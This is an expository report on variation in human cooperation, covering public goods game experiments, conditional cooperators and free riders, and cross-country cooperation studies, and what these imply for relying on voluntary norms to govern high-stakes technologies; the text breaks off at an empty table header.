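# Variation in human cooperation and the case for and against relying on voluntary norms when stakes are very high

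## What are cooperation, voluntary norms and high-stakes governance?

Social scientists use "cooperation" to mean helping others, or avoiding harm to them, at some personal sacrifice. A person who pays taxes honestly cooperates, and so does a laboratory that withholds a result that could help someone build a weapon. People cooperate more than other mammals do, but how much they cooperate varies widely between societies and also differs between individuals in the same society. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) describes societies in which people cooperate little beyond their hamlet or extended family, and nation states in which millions of people routinely cooperate.

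Governance means the rules, institutions and habits through which a society guides behavior. Some governance of dangerous technology relies on voluntary restraint, such as when scientists agree not to publish, companies promise to test before they sell, or governments sign treaties that no court can enforce. These arrangements work only if those who hold the technology choose to cooperate. If people differ widely in how cooperative they are, can promises and norms alone restrain all of them?

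### The social dilemma

The usual starting point is the social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In overfishing, a standard example, each boat profits from a larger catch, but the combined catch destroys the fishery. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who helped to establish the term in 1980, applied it only where each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) prefer a looser definition that also includes cases where refusing is tempting only at times, such as when one expects the others to refuse, and so covers failures that come from distrust alone.

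Economists study the dilemma in the laboratory with the public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one version with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Four players each hold 20 tokens, which the experimenters later exchange for real money. The players decide simultaneously and anonymously how many tokens to contribute to a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who contributed nothing. If each player gives everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows.

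| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |

When three players contribute everything, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The fourth player, who kept his 20 tokens, also receives 24 and ends with 44. He is a free rider, a person who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 tokens whatever the other three do, while the group as a whole loses 12.

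Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the same numbers and wrote the payoff rule as a formula. A player with endowment *y* who contributes *g* earns *y* − *g* + *a* × (the sum of all contributions), where *a* is the return per token to each player. A dilemma exists when *a* is below 1 but *a* times the number of players is above 1. Here *a* is 0.4 and there are four players, so the product is 1.6. Each contributed token therefore leaves its giver 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the other three players 1.2 tokens in total.

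Players who cared only about their own money, and knew that the others did too, would contribute nothing from the start. Real players do contribute at first. In Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games, contributions then fell, and in the last round between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing.

### Repetition, reputation and punishment

The table describes a single round between strangers. Most cooperation outside the laboratory is between parties who will meet again, or at least hear about one another, and this can change which choice is better for each party.

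Suppose the same four players keep meeting, and the other three stop contributing for good as soon as anyone free rides. The free rider gains 12 tokens in the current round, earning 44 instead of 32, but loses 12 in every later round, earning 20 instead of 32. Free riding therefore leaves him better off only if he expects less than one further round on average, meaning the chance of another round is below one half. Dal Bó tested this reasoning in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, using the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the problem. A random rule decided after each round whether the game continued. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the size of the effect closely matched the theory. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many such experiments and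 found cooperation more likely where it could be an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by being the one to stop cooperating.

Repeated interaction is less effective at sustaining cooperation in larger groups. A player who responds to cheating by no longer cooperating hurts only the cheater in a pair, but in a group of four also hurts two innocent players, who may then stop cooperating too. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, attribute the difficulty to a coordination problem in which players willing to reciprocate cannot agree on how to deal with the free rider, some of them end up worse off than others, and they lose the motivation to continue.

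Reputation extends cooperation beyond people who deal with each other directly. If people help only those who have helped others, a reputation for generosity becomes worth making sacrifices for. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes a model in which each person has a score for past help given, and an experiment in which participants favoured partners with high scores. Whether a good reputation is worth the sacrifice depends on the size of the population, how reliably information about past behaviour spreads and how many future interactions there will be.

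Punishment changes the payoffs. In Herrmann and colleagues' version of the game, players who have seen the contributions can assign deduction points to one another, and each point costs the punisher one token and the target three. If three contributors each assign two points to a lone free rider, his 44 tokens fall to 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing, while each punisher falls from 24 to 22. With a similar option, Fehr and Gächter's players contributed an average of 50 to 95 percent of what they held.

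Punishment has two weaknesses, though. First, each contributor would do better still if the other two paid for the punishing, so contributors are tempted to free ride on punishment too. Henrich and Muthukrishna call this the second-order free-rider problem. Second, both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 7,100 participants. The option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent in the first wave of games. Its effect on what groups earned after costs ranged from a 43 percent gain in some settings to a 44 percent loss in others, and the strongest predictor of this effect was whether players could talk to each other.

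### From norms to enforced rules

A norm is a shared rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples as minor as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms can also lead people to make real sacrifices. Henrich and Muthukrishna report an experiment in eight societies, from Tanzanian hunter-gatherers to residents of Berlin, in which children chose between keeping two rewards and splitting them evenly with an unknown partner. Some first watched a video of an adult from their own community calling one option good and the other bad. Across the societies, these children shifted towards the option the adult had praised, even when it was the selfish one.

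A norm of cooperation eases a social dilemma by changing what people expect others to do. People who are willing to contribute if others do have a reason to contribute once they believe that others will. This also makes norms fragile, because people who stop believing that others will comply lose much of their reason to comply themselves.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can force the promiser to keep. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a 2018 pledge by the AI company OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if it came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did. Unlike a norm, a commitment has a named promiser and a text that outsiders can compare with the promiser's conduct. A company that breaks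 its commitment faces no fine, but it may lose reputation, staff or customers.

A treaty without penalties goes a step further, because the states that join it accept a legal duty, and often a duty to report or consult as well. But no institution has the power to punish a violator. Other states may protest, withdraw or retaliate, but each acts on its own.

A rule is enforced when a body with the power to do so detects breaches and imposes penalties. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though getting to market quickly is worth a great deal to them. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability law, market pressure and the industry's own rules have made unsafe products expensive for firms to sell.

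These arrangements form a range, and real ones often fall between the types named here. American nuclear power companies, for example, inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions. Norms can also become formal rules. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that formal institutions often begin when decision makers put existing norms into writing. Enforcement also depends on norms, because no inspectorate can watch everybody, and inspection works best where most people would comply anyway.

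### Why cooperation fails

Cooperation can break down through unwillingness, through distrust or through honest disagreement, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another.

Most plainly, some people don't cooperate because they are unwilling to. The free rider with 44 tokens understands the game and trusts the others to contribute, but keeps his tokens because he prefers the money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a rarer group, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

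Distrust can prevent cooperation even among parties who all want it. Van Lange and colleagues describe the assurance dilemma, in which everyone does best when everyone cooperates, but a party who expects the others to defect does better to defect as well. Askell and colleagues give a formula for two AI companies, in which a company should develop its systems carefully if *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*. *p* is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Its own payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only its rival is and *d* if neither is. Suppose these payoffs are 10, 0, 8 and 4. Both companies then do best when both are careful, but each will cut corners unless it thinks the probability of the other being careful is above two thirds. In the public goods game above, a player who wants only tokens would free ride however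 much they trusted the others, because free riding earns more tokens at every value of *p*.

People can honestly disagree about whether a step is harmful without being greedy or suspicious of each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Their estimates of its value contain errors, and the actor with the highest estimate goes ahead, even if all the others have judged the step harmful. For example, until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure would. But lone dissenters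 are sometimes right. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity.

These failures can look the same from outside. A company that releases a poorly tested system may not care about the danger, may fear that a rival will release first, or may sincerely believe the system is safe. Penalties address indifference. Inspection helps with fear of rivals because it lets each company see what the others are doing. Sincere error requires shared evidence or an agreed way to decide who may proceed. A promise to act responsibly is especially weak against sincere error, because a company that wrongly believes its release is responsible will think it has kept the promise.

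### What makes the stakes high

In this report, stakes are high when the possible harm is very large, hard to reverse and likely to fall on outsiders. Bostrom counts an event as the devastation of civilization if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Much smaller disasters would still be very large. High-stakes harm is hard to reverse partly because a pandemic or a nuclear war cannot be undone, and partly because, in Bostrom's words, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," so knowledge stays in the world.

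Firms have weaker incentives to take care when the harm falls on outsiders. Customers can stop buying from a firm whose products injure them, but people who never bought the product do not have that option, and future generations cannot penalize anyone. Liability law restores some of the incentive, but a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra.

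Societies have made many technologies safer by learning from failure. After a fault injures people, investigators find the cause, and the makers or the law change something. Askell and colleagues call the consumer's version of this "wait and see", and they warn that it leaves the public exposed where a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible. The incentives that support cooperation in the laboratory have the same limitation. The free rider in the repeated game lost 12 tokens in every later round, so his restraint depended on there being later rounds. Likewise, a bad reputation or a fine matters only to someone who expects to be around to suffer it. Threats can still deter anyone who values what they stand to lose, which includes most people and most governments. The apocalyptic residual does not value those things, and threats have little effect on an actor who is sure that no harm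 will follow.

The laboratory game also limits the harm one person can do. One free rider among four costs the group 12 tokens out of 128, whereas one misuse of a sufficiently destructive technology could destroy nearly everything. Bostrom leaves open whether further invention will make such power easy to obtain, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it will not. Nuclear weapons have stayed in few hands partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Without such a barrier, the average person's readiness to cooperate offers little reassurance, and the risk depends heavily on how far the least cooperative people fall below that average.

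## How much do individuals differ in willingness to cooperate?

Two players who each put ten tokens into the shared fund may have different dispositions. One might give ten whatever the others did, while the other might give ten to match what he expected the group to give. An ordinary public goods game cannot distinguish them, because the experimenter sees what each player gave but not what he would have given if the others had behaved differently. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, got around this problem with a version of the strategy method, which now provides much of the evidence on differences between individuals.

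### Sorting players into types

The game was the four-player one described above, but each player made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. Players first stated a single amount to contribute. They then filled in a 21-row table with what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20.

A die then picked one player in each group. That player's contribution was taken from his table, while the other three gave their simple contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, so the experimenters looked up row 6 of the fourth player's table. If he had written 5 there, 23 tokens went into the project. Players had a reason to take every row seriously because any row could affect how much real money they earned. Each group played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish player who understood the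 rules would write 0 in all 21 rows.

Of the 44 Zurich students, 13 did exactly that. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, which made their tables hump-shaped. The last three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave less, and just 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than what the others gave.

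Forty-four students are a small sample, but larger studies have found a similar pattern. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found similar shares among 140 students. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and applied one set of definitions to all of them. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave a fixed, substantial amount whatever the others did.

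The exact shares vary considerably between studies. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, found far more conditional cooperators among Americans recruited online. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, a study of twins, found fewer. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) inferred types from how people in 134 Honduran villages actually played, and two fifths of them fitted no standard type.

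| Source | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% |
| Thöni and Volk | over 7,000 | 62% | – | about 10% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 | 79% | 14% | 3% |
| *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* | 282 | 44% | 25% | – |
| *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* | 134 villages | 48% | 9% | 3% |

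Some of this spread comes from definitions. Under the usual rule, which dates from 2001, a person who always gives a third of what the others give counts as a conditional cooperator, because his contributions rise with theirs. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) asked 265 Hungarians how much they would contribute, using imaginary money. By the 2001 rule, 80 percent were conditional cooperators and 7 percent were free riders, but only 43 percent matched the others exactly. The free riders' share rose to 24 percent when the definition also included people who never gave more than a quarter of their money and people who adjusted to the others but never gave more than them.

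### Why contributions decay

Groups usually don't settle into cooperation, even when most people in them are willing to cooperate if others do. Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 participants play ten further rounds, reshuffling the groups each time, and paid them for correctly guessing what the others would give. Contributions started at about 8 tokens on average and fell in all six sessions, and so did the guesses.

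To see how this can happen, suppose every player except the free riders starts by giving 8 tokens, and then expects the other three to give what they gave in the round before. The table tracks how much each of these players gives in three groups.

| Round | Four exact matchers | Three exact matchers and one free rider | Four partial matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
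| 3 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If four people each match the average of what the others gave in the previous round, they can keep giving 8 tokens forever. If a free rider replaces one of them, each matcher sees contributions of 8, 8 and 0 in the first round, and gives the average, 5.3, in the second. Each matcher then sees 5.3, 5.3 and 0, and gives 3.6. Contributions shrink by a third every round, even though three of the four players are willing to cooperate with people like themselves.

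The last group has no free rider. Its members follow the average of the tables that Fischbacher and Gächter's participants filled in, so each gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others give on average. When the others give 8, such a player gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4. Because each player gives less than the others gave on average, contributions fall towards 1.7 tokens.

Real contributions fell more slowly because people revised their expectations gradually. Participants' guesses were roughly a weighted average of what they had just seen (weight 0.42) and what they had previously believed (weight 0.57). Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with these beliefs and the participants' own contribution tables, and the simulated decline closely followed the real one. When they kept the beliefs but made every simulated player give exactly what they expected others to give,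 contributions barely fell. People therefore grew pessimistic because they had seen others give less, and their pessimism did not start the decline.

In their account, free riders only speed up a decline in contributions that would happen anyway. Keeping out openly selfish people would therefore not be enough to sustain voluntary norms. Contributions can fall nearly as far in a group of fairly decent people who each do slightly less than their share, unless something such as punishment holds contributions up.

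Partial cooperation does less damage where a group needs only part of its members' effort. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, simulated the evolution of populations in which a shared good appears almost all at once when average contributions pass one half, as when a hunt succeeds only if enough hunters join in. In groups of 8 to 13, about 55 percent of the population were hump-shaped players and about 24 percent were unconditional cooperators, and together they kept out pure free riders. Adding one unconditional cooperator to a group of hump-shaped players always pushes the average past the threshold, so that cooperator benefits from cooperating. Without the hump-shaped strategy, free riders took over in groups of nine or more. The result depends on the threshold, though, and if a single breach can cause the harm, restraint by half the group does very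 little to prevent it.

### Are conditional cooperators just confused?

All of this assumes that players understand the game. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) doubt this in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*. They had 845 people fill in the contribution table twice, once for a game with three other people and once for one with three computers. They told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that only their own earnings were at stake. Nobody can be generous or fair to a computer that earns nothing, so anyone who understood the game should have contributed nothing in the game with computers.

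Most participants contributed even when they played with computers. In those games, 69 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 76 percent in games with people, and average contributions were 89 percent as large. Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and free rode on computers, as the standard interpretation predicts. Burton-Chellew and colleagues think many players wrongly believe that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. A table with 21 blanks, one for each possible average contribution, may also suggest to unsure participants that their answers are supposed to vary.

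Contributions may also decline simply because players discover that giving loses money. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment that separately controlled whether players saw their own earnings and whether they could respond to others' contributions. Contributions fell fastest when players saw their own earnings, and more than half of the players said they wanted to make as much money as possible. However, the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game, which is odd if players have just learned that giving loses money. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

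One way defenders of conditional cooperation have replied is by teaching participants the game better. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang and colleagues (2024) let nobody play until they had answered every quiz question correctly, and reported that only 2.5 to 4 percent then misunderstood the game. This did not settle much, because 74 percent of participants in one of the two experiments still failed the comprehension question that earlier critics had used, as Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues could not show that the quiz made the difference because they had no comparison group with the older, less detailed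 instructions.

Changing the incentives is a more promising test, since a confused player should not respond sensibly to the change. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the financial incentives and identified about a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions when contributing raised the group's total earnings and stopped when it did not. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) also found that most of their participants put a positive value on what others earned.

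The computer experiment shows that people give for reasons other than concern for the recipient, but it doesn't rule out such concern, since someone who gives to computers out of habit or error may still care about people. Burton-Chellew and colleagues consider whether a habit of cooperating spills over into the laboratory, and answer that if it does, the laboratory is still a poor guide to what people prefer. That seems right, if incomplete, and it means that the usual 50 to 80 percent probably overstates how many people knowingly give up money to match strangers. Fallucchi and colleagues' figure of one quarter is more cautious. The difference matters most where people understand their own interests well and so are unlikely to be generous by mistake, as in a company whose accountants can weigh the cost of a safety test.

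### Do people keep their type?

The evidence partly supports the idea that a person's "type" is lasting. Fischbacher and Gächter had participants in half of their sessions fill in the contribution table before playing the ten rounds, and participants in the other half fill it in afterwards. The two sets of tables looked alike, so ten rounds of watching cooperation decline had not changed what people said they would do. But the correlation between a person's average giving in the table and in the game was moderate, at 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match.

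Eichenseer and Moser compared 232 participants' types in the public goods game with their types in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first and the other responds. Of those who cooperated as second mover only if their partner had, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, but so were 79 percent of all participants. Selfish players were much less consistent. Of those who never cooperated as second mover, only 35 percent were free riders in the public goods game, and more than half were conditional cooperators. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that the public goods game is harder to understand and that some selfish people look cooperative in it by accident.

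Differences between people grow with long experience. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 players each completed about 400 games of ten rounds. Most learned to stop cooperating shortly before the end of a game, and then progressively earlier, because whoever defects first gains. A significant minority kept cooperating for as long as their partners did.

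Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation comes from the interaction between a game's incentives and how much a person cares about others, and "is not a fixed trait." The same person can therefore cooperate in one setting and free ride in another, which makes it hard to predict conduct in a laboratory or a ministry from conduct in a game.

### Personality and genes

Psychologists have looked for traits that predict who will cooperate. The largest synthesis, *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), combines 770 studies using six economic games. The average correlations between traits and prosocial behavior ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. The trait with the highest correlation accounts for about 7 percent (0.26 squared) of the variation between people in prosocial behavior. The strongest predictors were traits related to willingness to exploit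 others when the chance arises.

Several predictors together explain only somewhat more of the differences in giving. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* combined sex, age, education, economic circumstances, attitudes to competition and willingness to take risks, and accounted for about 10 percent of the differences. People with a strong need to win gave less and, more surprisingly, so did people who disliked risk.

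Other researchers ask people to divide money between themselves and a stranger, then sort them by what they seem to want. Some people care about the total or about equality, and some care only about their own share. A third group, whom psychologists call competitors, will accept less money to finish further ahead of the other person. Pletzer and colleagues (2018) put competitors at about 12 percent of the population. They are a harder problem for voluntary norms than ordinary free riders, who don't mind others doing well.

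Twin studies estimate how much of the variation is genetic by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* applied this method to the contribution table and found fairly small genetic influences, which were larger for the rows in which the others gave a lot. Small estimates are expected because people do not fill in the table very consistently, and random variation in their answers counts as non-genetic. Still, these results do not suggest that genes largely determine whether a person will cooperate.

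### The harmful end of the distribution

Free riders in these games withhold help, which is very different from attacking someone. Criminal records are better evidence about serious harm, and they show far more lopsided differences between people.

Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions*, followed 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. About 96 percent had no conviction for violence. The 1 percent with three or more accounted for 63 percent of such convictions. Some of this concentration is unavoidable when only 4 percent of people have any conviction. But convictions were concentrated even among offenders, with about a quarter of them responsible for nearly two thirds.

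Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier surveys and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopathic. The estimate was 1.2 percent when they counted only studies that used the standard clinical interview and checklist. Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so these percentages depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Many people above the cutoff never commit a violent crime.

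Neither figure measures the share of people who would misuse a dangerous technology. Convictions record only offences that the police detected and a court punished. Building a weapon that could kill thousands also requires planning and technical skill, which most violent crime does not. People who work with dangerous materials have spent years in education and employment, which may filter out many persistent offenders, but it is less clear that this filters out callous people who obey the law.

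The figures support the earlier point that an average offers little reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people have access to some dangerous capability, and that training and hiring cut the share of remorseless people among them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Twenty would remain, and the risk would depend on what they want and whether anything stops them. Personality tests could not reliably identify them if the tests predict behavior no better than the traits in Thielmann and colleagues' synthesis do. Even among those twenty, very few would want mass destruction, a motive that neither games nor conviction records measure.

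The shares of conditional cooperators and free riders in the standard public goods game may be a somewhat too hopeful guide to restraint, even among people who mean no harm. Restraint usually means leaving alone something valuable that already exists, such as a world without a certain pathogen, whereas most experiments ask people to create something. *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) compared the two in five experiments with 2,584 participants, keeping the financial incentives the same. It found fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders when the group had to maintain a good than when it had to create one.

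## How much do societies differ in cooperation with strangers?

Most of the evidence on conditional cooperators and free riders comes from a few rich countries. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16 of the 18 studies in Thöni and Volk's synthesis took place in six Western countries. Norms for a dangerous technology have to hold wherever people can get the technology, so it matters whether people elsewhere behave the same way.

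Researchers who compare societies focus on impersonal cooperation, meaning cooperation with strangers, without ties of family or friendship or concern for reputation. Taxes, public services and vaccination campaigns depend on it because the people who contribute will never meet most of the people who benefit.

### One game in 125 countries

In the broadest comparison so far, *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) used the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 to give the same choice to 50,339 people in 125 countries, which are home to 92 percent of the world's population aged 15 and over. They weighted each sample to represent its country.

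In the American version, an interviewer told the respondent that he might be paired with another respondent from the United States. Each could take $100 or $70 for himself. If both took $70, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming. Someone who cares only about his own money takes $100, whatever he expects his partner to do.

For someone who values the donation, the choice is closer to the assurance dilemma described earlier. Suppose the donation is worth *v* dollars to him and he thinks his partner will take the $70 with probability *p*. Taking the $70 is worthwhile if *p* × *v* is more than the $30 he gives up. He must value the donation at more than $60 if he thinks the chance is 50 percent, but $34 is enough if he thinks it is 90 percent.

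Worldwide, 69 percent took the $70. The rate was 28 percent in Egypt and 91 to 92 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. By region, it ranged from 56 percent in sub-Saharan Africa to 86 percent in Australia and New Zealand.

The donation requires both partners to cooperate, so these differences are larger for pairs than for individuals. Each person's partner is a random compatriot who chooses separately, so the chance that both cooperate is the country's cooperation rate squared. That is about 8 percent in Egypt (0.28 × 0.28) and about 84 percent in the most cooperative countries. Pairs in those countries are about ten times as likely to succeed as pairs in Egypt, although individuals are only about three times as likely to cooperate.

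Egypt is an extreme case, however. More than half of respondents cooperated in 121 of the 125 countries, and more than three quarters cooperated in half of the countries. The standard deviation between countries, which measures how far a typical country lies from the average, was 12 percentage points, four times what chance would produce in samples of this size.

### Why an earlier synthesis found almost no difference

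Three years earlier, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They pooled 1,506 studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies and, after adjusting for ten study features that can affect cooperation, found very little variation between societies. They also tested 17 hypotheses about institutions, religion, values and ecology, and none of the proposed factors explained why one society would cooperate more than another. A parallel analysis of 514 studies from 41 American states gave the same result.

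The two projects also differ on which countries are more cooperative. Andre and colleagues found no correlation between their national rates and the earlier index across 65 countries.

One possible reason is that the pooled studies were too different to compare. They varied in group size, in payment, and in whether players could talk to or punish one another. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) records 312 variables for 2,636 such experiments, so adjusting for ten features leaves many others uncorrected. Suppose researchers in one country mostly studied pairs and those in another mostly studied large groups. With only a few studies, an analyst could not reliably separate the effect of group size from the effect of country. About 80 percent of the pooled studies used Western samples, which leaves roughly 300 for the rest of the world. Using one protocol everywhere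 avoids this problem.

The pooled studies might also have missed real differences because about 85 percent of them used students, who may resemble one another across countries more than their parents do. Andre and colleagues checked this by recalculating their own rates for younger respondents with at least a secondary education. These rates still had zero correlation with the earlier index, so the reliance on students probably does not explain the conflict.

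But with a single protocol, if people in some countries react unusually to one feature of the game, their reaction will look like a national difference in cooperation. Pooling many designs tends to average such reactions out.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) provide a check with another experiment that used one protocol everywhere. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, they gave 18,411 people 10 units of money each, imaginary in most countries, and let them send any number to a partner, who would receive double. The average share sent ranged from 34 percent in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia. Egyptians, who were by far the least cooperative in the climate game, sent 41 percent, almost exactly the average for all 42 nations. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the climate game counts people who cooperate while this one measures how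 much money they send. Still, national rates in the climate game account for only about 9 percent of the variation between countries in this one.

Countries probably differ in cooperation, because both single-protocol experiments found differences and their results partly agree. But a country's rate in one game only weakly predicts its rate in another, and the range from 28 to 92 percent probably exaggerates how much countries differ in cooperation generally.

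### What the climate game measures

Respondents' choices in the climate game depended on how much they cared about the climate as well as on their readiness to cooperate, and they had just answered a series of questions about global warming. Andre and colleagues have evidence that the game measures something broader, since countries with higher rates donated more blood and had higher COVID-19 vaccination rates. However, these comparisons do not adjust for wealth, which might explain both links. Rich countries tend to have better blood services and got vaccines sooner.

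Participants had almost no money at stake. The researchers planned to pay out in only one of 114 countries, chosen at random, and to only one in ten participants there. Each person in those countries therefore had about one chance in 1,140 that the choice would count, so taking the $70 cost less than three cents on average. In the other 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. The low stakes could have inflated the 69 percent, though probably not by much. Romano and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payments in Brazil, India and Poland and found no significant difference in cooperation.

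The sacrifice was also larger for respondents in poorer countries, because Andre and colleagues adjusted the sums for each country's prices but not for its incomes. Thirty dollars is six days' income for someone who lives on $5 a day, but less than a third of a day's income for someone who lives on $100. Romano and colleagues instead tied the value of each unit to the average hourly wage, which may be one reason they found smaller gaps between nations. Within countries too, people who cooperated in the climate game had incomes about 25 percent higher than those who did not. Poverty cannot explain all the variation, though, because the rate in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, was twice Egypt's.

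Two other features of the study limit what the 69 percent figure can show about restraint between rival nations. About 19 percent of the people Gallup asked declined to take part, and if uncooperative people were more likely to refuse, weighting by age or education cannot correct the result. Every partner was also a compatriot, and people in nearly all countries cooperate somewhat more with compatriots than with foreigners.

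### Why might societies differ?

In an early comparison, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 on public goods games in seven small-scale societies. According to Andre and colleagues, cooperation varied substantially and was related to market integration, the extent to which people buy and sell instead of producing for themselves, and to how important cooperation was in local life. Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, but fair dealing may also make trade easier, and seven societies are too few to settle the question.

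Other researchers explain the differences by formal institutions. Reliable courts and honest officials make it safer to deal with strangers, because a person who is cheated can get help. Cooperation could also strengthen institutions, since courts and tax offices work better where people are already inclined to cooperate.

A third explanation is family structure. Where people marry cousins, live in extended households and belong to clans, relatives can provide much of the help and protection that people elsewhere get from strangers or the state. The medieval Western church banned cousin marriage, and some scholars think the ban loosened these family ties and led people to rely more on outsiders. The Eastern church had a similar ban but enforced it less strictly, so its ban should have had less effect.

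Disease may also have mattered. Where strangers were likely to bring infection, people had good reason to keep to their own group, and they may have kept doing so after the danger passed.

Andre and colleagues did not test market integration in this way, but they found that all the other factors are associated with national cooperation rates in the expected direction. In the table, a coefficient of 0.5 means that countries one standard deviation higher on the factor have cooperation rates about 6 percentage points higher on average.

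| Factor | Coefficient | Variation between countries it accounts for | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
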